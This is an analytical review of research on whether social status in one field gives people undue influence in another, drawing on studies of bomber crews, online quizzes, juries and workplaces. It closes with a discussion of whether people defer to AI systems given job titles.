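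Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, ran an online quiz in which scores on estimating weights correlated with later scores on geography (r = 0.38). A player two standard deviations above average on weights would therefore tend to be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on geography, so it is sensible to trust her geography answers a little more than an average player's. Carry-over is any trust beyond that, such as treating her as though she were two standard deviations above average on geography too.

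A fair test has to measure how accurate advisers are in the second field and vary their status independently of that accuracy. Suppose participants have to predict which of two funds will do better, and can consult four advisers. One surgeon and one driver have each been right 75% of the time over several hundred predictions, and another surgeon and another driver 60% of the time. If participants know these records and still consult the 60% surgeon ahead of the 75% driver, the surgeon's status is making their predictions less accurate.

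The records have to be long, because after only four predictions a sensible person would still give some weight to anything else that might indicate ability, possibly including occupation. The experiments that set a skill against an irrelevant status come close to this design, but the experimenters made up the skill scores and nobody could be accurate on the task.

### Bomber crews

*Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews* (Torrance, 1954) reports that crew members' influence over a made-up story followed their rank. A story can't be wrong, so that task doesn't measure accuracy.

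The crews also faced problems with right answers. According to Berger and colleagues, the same order of influence held even when the pilot's opinion was "by objective standards incorrect". This is stronger evidence than the stories, because it suggests the pilots didn't get their way merely by being right.

Measuring the effect requires comparing how often crews accept right answers, and wrong ones, from each rank. If crews simply recognised good answers, they would accept a right answer from a gunner as often as from a pilot. Berger and colleagues give only the order of the ranks in their summary, not how often crews rejected a gunner's right answer or how large the gap between ranks was.

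Even a large gap would not prove that the crews acted unreasonably. Suppose pilots solve such problems half the time and gunners 30%. A crew that can't check the answers does best by backing the pilot, although this means rejecting the gunner whenever he alone is right. To show that rank had more influence than it deserved, a researcher would need to know how often each rank is right overall.

The pilot also had power over the others because he commanded the aircraft, and a gunner who embarrassed him over a puzzle would have to fly with him afterwards. Torrance's title refers to power differences, which seems a better description than status. In the crews whose members had never worked together, the pilots' influence can't have come from a record of good decisions, but even a new gunner knew that the pilot gave the orders.

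Later work on airline crews examined perceived competence. According to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, a summary of a 1998 paper by Milanovich, Driskell, Stout and Salas, people rated the pilot higher on every measure, including those unrelated to aviation. The paper attributes first officers' failure to challenge captains to status generalization rather than to timid or overbearing personalities. The ratings fit that explanation but don't measure influence, since someone can think highly of a captain's general ability without taking his advice on pensions.

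### Why prestige might spread

Henrich and Gil-White theorize that people defer to prestigious individuals in order to learn from them. They predicted that prestige could be confined to one field. For example, someone who doesn't care about grass hockey has no reason to defer to a person admired for playing it. But they also predicted that "prestigious individuals are influential even beyond their domain of expertise".

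They expected the broader influence for two reasons. One is that skills transfer. Somebody who has mastered a martial art may have learned to control their emotions and work towards a goal, which helps with many other things. This gives people a good reason to listen, so the resulting influence isn't carry-over in the strict sense.

The other reason is that people can't easily tell what makes someone successful. A young hunter doesn't know whether the best hunter in the village succeeds because of his arrows, his early start or his prayers, so he copies all three. Henrich and Gil-White argued that natural selection therefore favoured a general tendency to copy successful people, which gives those people influence on many subjects.

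This second argument has a gap. The young hunter copies the older man's prayers because he wants to be good at hunting. Following the man's views on whom to marry or how to treat a fever would be a further step. Indiscriminate copying could lead to both, but evidence that he copies the prayers isn't evidence that he would follow those views.

### Whom people copy in a quiz

Brand and colleagues tested how far prestige spreads by letting it develop during a quiz. They recruited 397 people online in groups of about ten. Each player had 15 seconds to answer each of 100 two-choice questions on geography, art history, identifying languages and estimating weights. Players could answer for themselves or copy someone else in the group, and they scored a point for each right answer, whether or not it was copied.

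In the first 60 questions, players who chose to copy could see how well the others had scored on the current topic. The typical player picked the highest scorer 96% of the time. Each player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them. This measures prestige better than a label made up by an experimenter, because players had earned it from people who could see their scores.

In the last 40 questions, players no longer saw the scores. Those who wanted to copy another player had to choose between two kinds of information about the others, and the two kinds offered differed between conditions. The percentages for the preferred information are the model's estimates converted into probabilities for a typical player.

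| Information on offer | Preferred information | How often players who copied chose it | Share of questions on which players copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige on this topic, or on a different one | This topic | 95% | 18% |
| Prestige on all topics, or on a different one | All topics | 92% | 14% |
| Prestige on this topic, or on all topics | This topic | 94% | 20% |
| Prestige on a different topic, or a random ID number | Different topic | 89% | 7% |

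Players clearly preferred to copy people with prestige on the relevant topic when they could see it. When they couldn't, most of those who copied still chose someone with prestige on another topic over someone with a random number.

The last row is the experiment's closest match to the surgeon's pension tip, but the 89% applies only when players decided to copy, which they did on about one question in 14. They relied on their own judgment for the rest. Players used prestige from another topic to choose whom to copy, but it didn't often lead them to copy in the first place.

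That row is also hard to compare with the others because Brand and colleagues ran the last condition later, with new players. Judging by the published averages, these players got about 39 of the first 60 questions right, compared with 44 or 45 in the other conditions, although the procedure up to that point was the same for everyone. They seem to have been weaker or perhaps less attentive players, which may explain some of the difference in copying and most of the difference in total scores.

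Players were right to prefer prestige from other topics to a random ID number, as they did in the last row. Scores on different topics had correlations between 0.29 and 0.55, so a player who was good at one topic was more likely than average to be good at another, whereas a random ID number carries no information. The experiment doesn't show that players gave this prestige more weight than it deserved.

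If anything, players may have relied too much on prestige from the current topic, which they nearly always chose when offered both kinds. A player's first-round score across all topics predicted later geography scores better (0.59) than the first-round geography score did (0.47). Even the art score was a better predictor (0.55). Each topic had only 15 questions in the first round, so luck affected a single topic's score more than the overall score, which came from 60. The comparison is only approximate, because these correlations are between scores, whereas players saw how often others had been copied.

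Players in the quiz could keep the topics apart unusually easily, because a button showed whether the prestige came from "this topic" and they had already tried every topic themselves. Brand and colleagues suggest that people who know little about two fields may not see a boundary between them. Someone unfamiliar with science might ask a biologist about physics because both are scientists, while a chemist would look for a physicist. They note that during the pandemic many scientists began following epidemiologists on Twitter, while people outside science may have thought any biologist was equally worth listening to.

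Much of what looks like blind deference to fame could come from people grouping experts too broadly. A patient who asks his surgeon about pensions may vaguely group surgeons and fund managers together as "clever professional people", and have no fund manager to ask. He may not think that surgical skill helps with pensions. Sociologists would say he is treating occupation as a diffuse characteristic.

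### Children, villages and clubs

In one experiment that Brand and colleagues review, children watched bystanders pay attention to one adult and ignore another. Even at three and four, the children preferred to copy the adult who got attention only in the activity they had seen. When the adults had been using an unfamiliar object, the children copied that adult's choice of object but not of food. When the adults had been choosing food, the children copied the choice of food but not of object.

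It is less clear whether that was a response to prestige. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* warns that such studies use "prestige" ambiguously, and argues that biases in children up to about age five may have other causes. A child who looks where the bystanders are looking will see more of what the favoured adult does with the object, and may copy it for that reason alone.

Brand and colleagues also cite two studies of existing communities. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, the men villagers listed as important were more likely to hold formal positions, but knew no more about medicinal plants than others did. In chess, kayaking and other clubs in Cornwall, members' prestige ratings were related to holding a position such as captain or secretary, but not to how well people did in a quiz the group took together.

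These findings suggest that knowledge of one subject doesn't always bring general prestige. They don't show whether general prestige brings influence on that subject. But they do give Tsimane villagers a reason not to follow their important men on medicinal plants, because those men knew no more about the plants than others did.

### Status that travels in a person's behaviour

A person can also have influence in two groups without anyone in the second knowing about the first. In *Social Status Across Contexts*, Lawless DesJardins (2016) had 346 people do up to four activities, each with a different group. The same people tended to gain status each time, though this tendency was only moderate.

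Personality could explain much of that. Extraverted and conscientious people gained more status in all four activities, and presumably would have done so whichever activity came first. In a second study, 651 people described 267 participants they knew, and a participant's status varied considerably from one relationship to another. Most people's status therefore seems to depend on who they are with, though character also has some stable influence.

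Fernandes (2019), in *The Dynamic Nature of Status Across Groups*, tested whether status in one group itself has an effect in the next. Participants moved between two groups with no members in common. Their status in the first group helped to predict how they saw themselves, how they spoke and how much status their new teammates gave them, even after accounting for their position in the second group. The new teammates knew nothing about the first group, so Fernandes concludes that the earlier status influenced the teammates only through how participants behaved.

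Fernandes also found that people who had lost status overestimated how much they still had, and people who had gained it overestimated how much they had gained. Both groups would tend to act as if they had more status than they did. A surgeon whose colleagues have listened to her all morning may speak in the same tone at a meeting of her neighborhood association, where nobody knows her job. If the others go along with her, her status has carried over, but through her confidence rather than their respect for surgeons. Similarly, the first juror to propose a foreperson seems to benefit from speaking first.

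This makes it hard to tell from ordinary observation whether people are deferring to status. Someone who saw the association follow the surgeon's advice about the roof might blame the members for being impressed by her profession, even though none of them knew she was a surgeon.

### Shared politics is a different thing

*Epistemic Spillovers* (Marks et al., 2019) came closer to a fair test than any of these studies, but it tested political agreement instead of status. Participants could learn other people's political views and skill at sorting shapes. They then chose whom to consult when sorting shapes themselves. They tended to choose people who shared their politics, even when others were better at the task, and they wrongly thought like-minded people were better at it.

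The result shows that an irrelevant fact about an adviser can distort people's view of a record they have had the chance to see. It isn't evidence about status, though, because status is a ranking that people at both the top and the bottom tend to recognise. Bus drivers and surgeons, for example, mostly agree about which job has more prestige. Political agreement produces no such shared ranking. People on the left may prefer an adviser for the same political views that lead people on the right to avoid her, and neither group need think that she stands higher in society.

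Sociologists treat status and shared group membership as rival explanations of influence. Status characteristics theory predicts that people will defer to those of higher status, and social identity theory predicts that they will defer to members of their own group. In *Effects of Group Status and Identity Alignment on Social Influence*, Beavan (2024) ran three studies to separate the two effects and found that partners from a participant's own group had strong influence whatever their status. A patient might follow a surgeon's pension tip because they belong to the same church, and would then follow a tip from a bus driver in that church just as readily.

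An experimenter could test status in the same way by keeping the shapes and the advisers' records but telling participants the advisers' occupations instead of their politics. If participants then thought surgeons were better at sorting shapes than equally accurate drivers, status would have carried over in the strict sense.

### Records, feedback and time

Visible scores had a strong effect in the quiz. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) had already found in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* that players used prestige only when they couldn't see scores, and only when prestige had some relation to success. People have much less need to judge by prestige when they can see who gets the answers right.

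Outside a quiz, people usually have to build such a record themselves by finding out whether past advice was right. How long this takes depends on how wrong their first impression is. Suppose the patient thinks the surgeon's financial tips are right either 90% or 50% of the time, and considers 90% four times as likely. If the true figure is 50%, she will typically need to check five or six tips before she considers 50% four times as likely instead. If the two possibilities are 70% and 60%, and the true figure is 60%, the same reversal takes about 120 tips. These numbers are invented, but they show why people can quickly recognize a hopeless adviser and still overrate a slightly worse-than-expected one for years.

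Many decisions provide no feedback. Jurors rarely learn whether their verdict was right. The quiz players never found out which of their answers were correct, so they could not tell when someone they copied was wrong.

Status should have less influence when people work together over time and can see the results. Berger and colleagues mention some evidence that age, sex, occupation and similar categories have the most effect in groups without a long shared history. In *My Boss Is Younger, Less Educated, and Shorter Tenured*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that age, education and length of service may shape how competent a supervisor seems in a laboratory or at a first meeting, when people have little else to judge by, but that employees rely on these markers less as they see how the supervisor performs.

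That is a reasonable argument, but it is a premise of their studies, which mainly tested when employees regard their firm's promotion system as fair. In a survey of 354 employees in Chinese companies, those who thought their supervisor less competent considered the system fairer if the supervisor was older, better educated or longer serving than they were. This was particularly true of employees who felt they had little power at work. The employees rated competence themselves and already knew their supervisor fairly well, so the supervisor's age, education and length of service could still have influenced those ratings.

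The finding suggests how someone can keep their status after others stop believing they are competent. An employee may have seen her boss make poor decisions and stopped trusting his judgment, yet still think he is entitled to the job because he has a degree and twenty years' service. She no longer defers to him in the sense used here, though he still makes the decisions.

The effect of initial status can also grow over time, because people need opportunities to build a record. If a new team lets the surgeon speak first and gives her the interesting problems, after a year she will have some successes and the driver may have none. The team will then judge them by performance, as Li and colleagues expect, but that performance will partly reflect the original difference in status.

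### When to expect it

Status probably carries over most strongly when people can't see anyone's record in the second field, won't find out who was right, and don't know enough to tell the two fields apart. All three conditions hold for most patients of a famous heart surgeon when she gives her views on diet. She may know more about diet than they do, but they can't easily judge how much more.

I expect status in one field to bring little influence in another when the fields are clearly different and people can easily rely on their own judgment or find someone with the relevant standing, as in the quiz. The influence should nearly disappear when people believe the fields are unrelated, as with professors and basketball, or when they can see a long record of results. The claim about records is more a prediction than a finding. Participants in the shape-sorting experiment could also see records,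 yet they still preferred worse advisers who shared their politics. Until someone runs that experiment with surgeons, we can't assume that people would set aside a surgeon's prestige more readily than they set aside political loyalty.

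## Why people yield, and when yielding is reasonable

Whether people would set aside a surgeon's prestige depends partly on why they yield to it. Suppose the bus driver on the jury learns that surgeons are no better than anyone else at spotting lies. If he was yielding because he thought the surgeon was the better judge, he should stop. But if it was because he expected the other ten jurors to side with her, the news gives him no reason to stop unless they hear it too.

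The table gives four explanations for yielding. More than one can be true of the same person.

| Explanation | Why the driver yields | What should make him stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from status | He thinks surgeons are abler, so she is probably right | Learning that surgeons are no better at this |
| Third-order inference | He thinks most people rank surgeons above drivers, so the jury will go with her | Learning that these jurors don't think that way |
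| Legitimacy | He thinks the others would disapprove if he challenged her | A secret ballot |
| Exchange | He wants to stay close to her and learn from her | Having nothing to learn from her, or never seeing her again |

### Inferring ability from status

According to status characteristics theory, people yield because they take status as a sign of ability. If so, they should yield even when they have no reason to please the other person and earn money only for their own accuracy. The Hamburg estimation teams came close to these conditions. Members gave a leader much more weight when they heard that the experimenters had chosen him for accuracy or confidence, although pleasing him earned them nothing.

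Two other results suggest that people sometimes yield for some reason other than expecting the other person to be right more often. In the S2/Q2 experiments, women with the worse label thought, on average, that they were slightly better at the task than the partners they had been deferring to. And in about a third of decisions, people followed a leader's guess about a coin toss.

### Guessing what most people think

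*Status Hoarding* (2026), a study of how higher-status people get credit for others' work, distinguishes three levels of expectation. The driver's first-order expectation is his own view of how he compares with the surgeon. His second-order expectation is what he thinks her view of this is. His third-order expectation is what he thinks people in general believe, which the sociologist Shelley Correll and colleagues call "what everyone knows that everyone knows".

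Third-order expectations matter most when a decision has to satisfy other people. In a proposal for a research grant that began in 2008, Correll and Zuckerman illustrate this with the saying that no one ever got fired for buying IBM. A manager may privately think a cheaper computer is just as good, but if the computers break down, she will find it easier to defend having chosen the brand most people would have bought.

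Correll and Zuckerman predicted that such a manager will favour the high-status option if she knows only that her audience is aware of the usual ranking, and will favour it less if she suspects that they reject that ranking. Someone who used status only to judge quality would treat the audience's views only as further evidence of which computer is better.

Correll and colleagues later found support for the general idea in three experiments. High-status options gained an advantage even though their status didn't show which option was better and nobody involved in the decision personally preferred them. The ratings Bianchi and Walker collected also fit this idea, because participants saw a much smaller gap between the labels than they thought most people would.

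The evidence from *Status Hoarding* is more mixed. Participants thought that a higher-status worker would be more likely to report a stolen idea to a supervisor, as the theory predicts. But their expectations didn't explain the difference in the way it predicts.

Other behaviour is also easily mistaken for third-order inference. Lynn and colleagues, in *Why is the Pack Persuasive?*, point out that people may choose a popular option merely because its popularity makes them notice it. If the surgeon's opinion is the only one the driver heard clearly, he may adopt it without thinking about what the others believe.

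### Fear of penalties

People may also yield because challenging someone of higher rank seems out of order. *An Empirical Test of Legitimation as a Status Process* (Shelly and Shelly, 2011) divides legitimacy into validity, the group's shared understanding that a ranking governs how its members behave, and propriety, an individual's own belief that the ranking is right. The driver may think it absurd for a surgeon to lead a discussion about honesty (no propriety), but keep quiet because everybody else accepts her lead (validity).

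In 1986 Ridgeway and Berger proposed that people treat high positions in a group as rewards, and expect people with high status outside the group to get them. If so, an able person with low outside status should have trouble getting others to accept her orders, even if they know she is good at the task. If people instead defer because they infer ability from status, she should not have this trouble, since proven skill should count for more than an irrelevant status.

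*Legitimacy, Compliance, and Gender in Peer Groups* measured how far people in same-sex pairs complied when the higher-ranking partner tried to order them about. Among men, compliance was highest when the partner's rank rested on consistent outside advantages, lower when the two were peers, and lowest when the partner had high ability but low outside status. This is good evidence that ability alone doesn't make a ranking legitimate, at least among men. But a person can obey an order without trusting the judgment behind it, so the result bears more on who can give orders than on whose opinions people believe.

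Groups may reward yielding as well as punish resistance. Ridgeway and Nakagawa (2017), in *Is Deference the Price of Being Seen as Reasonable?*, gave 188 American adults an online word test. They told each participant that they had scored 3 out of 10 and that two teammates had scored 6 and 7. Participants then imagined disagreeing with a teammate on the next task. They could explain their choice and then either go along with the teammate's or stick to their own.

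Participants thought the team would be more likely to see them as reasonable if they deferred (about 5.1 on a seven-point scale) than if they held out (2.7). About 70% said they would defer. In a second experiment, participants with the higher scores gave similar answers about how they would see a low scorer who deferred or held out. They approved of deference almost as much when the low scorer deferred to the other teammate as when he deferred to them, so their approval was not just gratitude for getting their own way.

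The teammates and their discussion were fictional, so these ratings are people's predictions of how they and others would react. The test scores are a bigger problem. If we take them at face value and assume independent mistakes, the member who scored 3 would be right and the one who scored 7 wrong on 9% of questions (0.3 × 0.3). The reverse would happen on 49% (0.7 × 0.7). It would be unreasonable for the lower scorer to hold out against those odds, so the ratings needn't reflect any rule that lower-status people should defer. A better test would use a status difference unrelated to the task, but Ridgeway and Nakagawa leave differences such as race and gender to future research.

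### Paying for access to a teacher

*The evolution of prestige* describes deference as something learners give a skilled person in exchange for time with them. If this is why people yield, they should yield most to someone they will meet again who has a skill they want. Yet participants in the two-answer experiments yield to strangers at another console, who can't teach them anything. The exchange account can't explain those results directly, though people may bring habits into the laboratory that they formed with real teachers.

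Evidence from the Tsimane suggests that people can respect someone's skill without giving him more influence. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) describes a study in which good hunters received much more respect than poor ones, but had no more influence when the community met to settle a dispute. Formal education and fluent Spanish did predict influence at those meetings. The result is consistent with the exchange account, because a young man who flatters a good hunter to learn from him needn't accept the hunter's view of a quarrel between neighbours. But the result also means that this kind of deference may explain little about whose judgment people follow outside a field.

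All four explanations work better when people feel some need to consider the other person's view. Oldmeadow and colleagues weakened that need in an experiment with 69 students, who believed their partner came from a different university. Those who were thinking of themselves as members of their own university, and identified strongly with it, gave the partner's decisions less weight and kept their own answers more often.

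When people yield in private experiments, the best explanation seems to be that they treat status as a sign of competence, since they have no audience to satisfy. Jurors and office workers do have an audience, so how they expect others to react probably matters more than laboratory results suggest.

### When switching pays

So far the question has been why the driver yields. Whether he should depends on how often each of them is right. Suppose that he is right 60% of the time on questions like whether a witness lied, and that the surgeon is right a share q of the time. There are only two possible answers, so whenever they disagree exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is the surgeon is:

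0.4q / [0.4q + 0.6(1 − q)]

If she is also right 60% of the time, the chance that she is right when they disagree is 0.24/0.48, or 50%. If her job leads him to put her accuracy at 65%, that chance rises to 0.26/0.47, or about 55%.

He should then switch every time they disagree, which would make him right in 55% of disagreements. Never switching would make him right in 45%, and switching 55% of the time, to match her chance of being right, would make him right in only about 51%. Over 20 disagreements, always switching gives him about two more right answers than never switching.

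By this reasoning, anyone who thinks their partner is even slightly better should have a stay rate of zero. Lower-status participants usually have rates of 0.5 or more, but they aren't necessarily stubborn, because people are surer of some answers than of others. If the driver is 80% sure that the shopkeeper told the truth, the surgeon has a 32% chance of being right when she disagrees, so he should keep his answer.

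If his confidence matches how often he is right, and she is equally accurate on all questions, he should switch to her answer whenever his confidence in his own is below her accuracy. Raising his estimate of her accuracy from 60% to 65% then changes his decision only when his confidence is between those two figures. This may be partly why a status difference typically moves stay rates by only a few points.

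If the driver knows she won her title by lot, it gives him no reason to switch. He still estimates her accuracy at 60%, the same as his own, so he expects to do equally well whether he switches or stays. Following the title would hurt him only if she were less accurate than he is. If she were right half the time, for example, he would be right in 40% of their disagreements if he always switched and 60% if he never did.

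### Does the surgeon's job justify the higher estimate?

The driver has no record of the surgeon's judgments about witnesses, so his case for yielding rests on her job. It needs four premises:

1. Surgeons have more general ability than bus drivers, on average.
2. General ability helps people tell whether a witness is lying.
3. The driver has no better evidence about which of them is right.
4. His mistakes and the surgeon's are independent.

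The first is plausible for surgeons, who have to pass many difficult exams. It is less safe to assume about status that people gain inside a group. Six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* found that overconfidence raised people's status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups, and that it made them behave in ways that looked competent.

Prestige can be a good guide to skill. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, men with a high reputation as hunters had better aim, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, although their eyesight was no sharper. But Jiménez and Mesoudi think it is hard to say whether prestige generally goes with skill, partly because some studies measured how knowledgeable people seemed instead of how much they knew.

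The second premise is weaker. Suppose that surgeons are one standard deviation above bus drivers in general ability, which has a correlation of 0.2 with skill at judging witnesses, and that one standard deviation of that skill is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy. The surgeon's job then justifies raising the estimate of her accuracy by 1 × 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, from 60% to 61%, and she would be right in about 51% of disagreements. These figures are invented, but they show how a real advantage in one ability can become a much smaller advantage in another. Without other evidence, the driver should still switch to her view. But almost any other evidence would outweigh a 51% chance, including his having had a better view of the witness.

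The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, discusses experts who judge questions outside their field. They may lack the other field's evidence, the skills to assess it, or both. Ballantyne's advice is mainly for the experts, who should usually be less confident in such judgments. The same reasoning applies to people deciding whether to believe them. A surgeon has practice in weighing evidence, but to judge a question in another field she also needs that field's evidence.

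Ballantyne also points out that many questions belong to more than one field, so people can't always stay within their own. If the shopkeeper had a head injury, the driver should trust the surgeon about its effects on memory, but shouldn't trust her judgment of the witness to the same degree.

To get better evidence, the driver could ask the surgeon for her reasons. If he can check them against his own notes, he no longer needs to rely on her job. This is harder when the reasons are technical. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) addresses this problem by asking how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman suggests looking at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their qualifications, signs of bias, and their past record.

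Goldman thinks a person's past record may be the best evidence of expertise, because laypeople can often check it without understanding the field. Somebody who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. A surgeon on a jury has a qualification, but in the wrong field for judging witnesses, and the other jurors have no record of the surgeon's past verdicts to check.

Even a track record can mislead if status helped to create it. In the first experiment in *Status Hoarding*, participants were more likely to credit a higher-status person with a valuable contribution. If a team credits the surgeon with the driver's ideas, anyone who later compares their records will find what looks like independent evidence that surgeons have better ideas.

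When only two people disagree, the assumption that their mistakes are independent matters less than it seems. If the driver and surgeon heard the same misleading testimony and tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often, but whoever is more accurate overall will still be right in most of their disagreements.

Shared mistakes matter much more when the driver goes by how many jurors disagree with him. If he and three other jurors are each right 60% of the time, and the three independently reach the opposite answer to his, there is a 69% chance that they are right. If two of them copied the surgeon, the driver faces only one independent opinion, and the chance falls back to 50%. Goldman makes the same point about a guru's followers, who believe whatever he says and whose agreement therefore adds no evidence beyond his own word.

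People don't reliably correct for such copying. Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence as mixed and suggest that much depends on how people expect each speaker to respond to earlier ones. To correct for copying in a jury room, the driver would need to know which jurors had made up their minds before the surgeon spoke.

When the question is what to do, deferring is reasonable only if the adviser also wants what the listener wants, a condition the driver's argument leaves out. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* argues that a learner must know or infer other people's preferences to choose whom to copy. A surgeon who can afford to lose half her savings may sensibly pick a pension fund that would be a bad choice for a bus driver, even if she understands funds better than he does.

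### What yielding does to a group

Defenders of hierarchy would object that the driver's accuracy isn't all that matters, because a group also has to reach agreement and get its members to contribute. The lecture *Status as a Form of Inequality* (2018) describes status as a cultural blueprint for managing a tension: everyone gains from working together, but everyone also wants as much as possible for themselves. Ridgeway and Nakagawa suggest that groups give esteem and influence to those they expect to contribute most, which encourages people to contribute and settles whose suggestions the group will follow.

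Cameron Anderson and Robb Willer defended a limited version of this view in 2014, arguing that status hierarchies can help groups but don't always do so, for example when a group gives high status to the wrong people. Disagreement over status can also do harm, and *Hierarchy and Its Discontents* links it to members contributing less and groups performing worse. In an emergency, a crew may do better if everyone follows a mediocre plan than if members argue over several good ones.

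The main drawback of yielding is that the group loses what its lower-ranked members know. This can happen even when each of them yields for a good reason. Suppose five people have to answer a question with two options. Four of them are right 60% of the time, the fifth, a surgeon, is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each of the four would be right more often by adopting the surgeon's answer. But if they all do so, the group will be right 65% of the time, whereas a majority vote on all five original answers would be right 70% of the time.

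In this example, the group would do better by following the surgeon only if she were right more than about 73% of the time. The advantage of voting shrinks if the members tend to make the same mistakes, as jurors may if they all heard the same convincing liar. Groups also give up the protection of a vote when they follow a leader whose answer is wrong, as the groups that Richey and Brosnan studied tended to do on the puzzle about Linda.

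Voting doesn't help if only one member has the crucial information. When a jury must decide whether a passenger could have jumped from a moving bus, eleven jurors who know nothing about the rear door's lock can outvote the driver. They need him to tell them about it, but he may not if he assumes that the surgeon would have mentioned anything important, or that people will find him unreasonable for disagreeing with her.

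Magee and Galinsky argue that hierarchies reinforce themselves. Silence may contribute to this. If a driver keeps quiet, the others have no chance to find out that he is sometimes right, and over time the ranking can become harder to correct.

Groups can get some of the benefits of hierarchy without silencing people. In Ridgeway and Nakagawa's experiments, the people who earned respect by deferring had first explained their own choice. A jury could go further by having everyone write down an answer and a reason before the surgeon speaks. The jurors could then compare twelve separate opinions, including the driver's note about the door, even if he didn't feel able to argue with the surgeon.

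## Deference to machines given a rank or title

The jurors, students and soldiers in the studies discussed so far deferred to people, or to partners they took for people. Some firms now give positions to AI systems too. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks on their own) on its organisation or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate.

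Suppose the bus driver's depot installs a route-planning program. The company could call it "the planning tool" or "the chief planner" without changing the software. One morning the program's route crosses a bridge that the driver thinks is closed. If he is more likely to take that route when the program is called "the chief planner", he is deferring to its title.

### Four conditions for the human findings to transfer

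Status characteristics theory predicts this deference only if four things are true:

1. The driver treats the program as a party with a standing of its own, and not as a piece of equipment.
2. He thinks he ought to take its answers into account, which is one of the theory's scope conditions.
3. The title makes him think the program is abler.
4. He changes his answer because of this.

A driver who takes the route may not have met the other three conditions. He may follow the program because the depot requires it, because checking is a nuisance, or because its last two hundred routes were good.

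Many experiments test whether people prefer advice from a machine or from a person, but they don't test the effect of giving the machine a title. Testing that requires giving different titles to the same machine with the same output. It also helps to give a person the same titles, because if the titles don't affect how people treat a person, finding no effect with a machine proves little.

### Machines as social parties

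In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that people treat computers and televisions much as they treat other people, without intending to and often while denying it. They called this the media equation. According to Griffin's textbook chapter *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass published more than forty reports of experiments supporting this. People were polite to computers, for example, and readily considered them teammates. If Reeves and Nass were right, the driver will treat the chief planner as a kind of colleague even if he would laugh at the suggestion.

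Nass tested whether people responding to a machine are really responding to whoever programmed it. He had a computer tutor two groups, and told one that they were working with programmers and the other that they were working with a computer. The first group rated the machine as less competent and less friendly, which suggests that the second group weren't thinking of programmers. But on screen, the computer also referred to itself as "I" in the first group and "this computer" in the second, and some people may just have disliked a machine that used "I".

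Adults don't always respond to machines as they do to people. In a 2018 experiment that Bower describes for *Science News*, a group of robots gave the same wrong answers in a simple visual task, as Asch's confederates had. Schoolchildren tended to repeat the robots' answers, but adults, who often go along with human groups, resisted. The robots had no rank, but the adults' resistance to a unanimous group suggests that a title might not make adults defer to a robot either.

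*What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026) measured how much of a mind people attribute to an AI. In one experiment, 485 students imagined that a person or an AI, described as either a "teammate" or a "support", had joined their team. On a seven-point scale, the students rated people 5.9 on average for agency, the capacity to plan and pursue goals, and the AI 4.5. For conscious experience, such as having feelings, they rated people 5.9 and the AI 2.7.

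The students therefore saw the AI as able to plan but hardly able to feel. That may be enough for the first condition, since an AI could have a reputation for good plans even if nobody considers its feelings. It fits less well with status as esteem and respect, since people can admire a chess program without worrying about what it thinks of them.

### Whether people feel bound to listen

People don't have to listen to a program the way jurors have to listen to each other. A driver can close a route planner without being rude to anyone, so he may ignore its answers, whatever its title.

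An employer can make employees pay attention to a machine's output. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes trust in a system from reliance on it and from the authority that an organisation's rules give to its output. Employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting that it should decide for them. A system can also gain influence when the rules change, even if its abilities stay the same. If a depot makes a driver explain in writing every departure from the route a program has planned, he will depart from it less often. He would do the same if the company called the program a tool, so he is obeying the company rather than deferring to a title.

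Many people also doubt that a machine should hold a position at all. Of the managers Wiles and colleagues used as a baseline, 57% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable with an AI agent on their organisation chart. Neither question was about working under an AI. A manager who objects to a program being on the chart would probably not feel obliged to defer to it.

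### Labels and perceived ability

In the oldest experiment on labelled machines, Nass, Reeves and Leshner (1996) showed participants one tape of news stories and another of scenes from comedies such as *Cheers*. Half watched both tapes on a television set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The others watched the news on a set labelled "News Television" and the comedies on one labelled "Entertainment Television".

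Everyone watched the same tapes, but participants who watched them on the "specialist" sets rated the news as more interesting, important, informative and disturbing. They also found the comedies more relaxing and somewhat funnier, and rated the picture as clearer and its colour as better. Griffin reports only the direction of these differences, not their size.

Reeves and Nass took this as strong evidence for the media equation, because no viewer believes that a television set can improve the programmes it shows. In status theory, "News Television" resembles a specific status characteristic. But the label may have worked without making the set seem more competent. The word "news" could have put viewers in the mood for news, as a sign on the wall might. One group also used a single set while the other used two. And since the participants only rated what they watched, the experiment can't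 show whether they would have believed a disputed claim more readily on a specialist set.

*Status processes in human-computer interactions* (Posard, 2014) applied status theory to machines. Participants worked on a gender-neutral task with a computerised partner called either James or Julie. In many societies people treat gender as a diffuse status characteristic, so if the status of a name transfers to a machine, James should seem more capable. Participants rated the two machines' performance equally. However, they estimated that Julie would cost 25% less to buy than James, according to a research brief by the Institute for Gender and the Economy.

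The brief suggests that a question about money may bring to mind the belief that women perform less well. Another explanation is that price depends on what other people will pay. Someone who thinks the machines are equally good can still expect buyers to value James more, which is a third-order expectation. The price gap is weak evidence that participants privately thought James was better, and their performance ratings are evidence against it. The ratings aren't conclusive either, because participants had just worked with the machine and could judge it by what they had seen. A name might have more effect on someone who hasn't used the computer.

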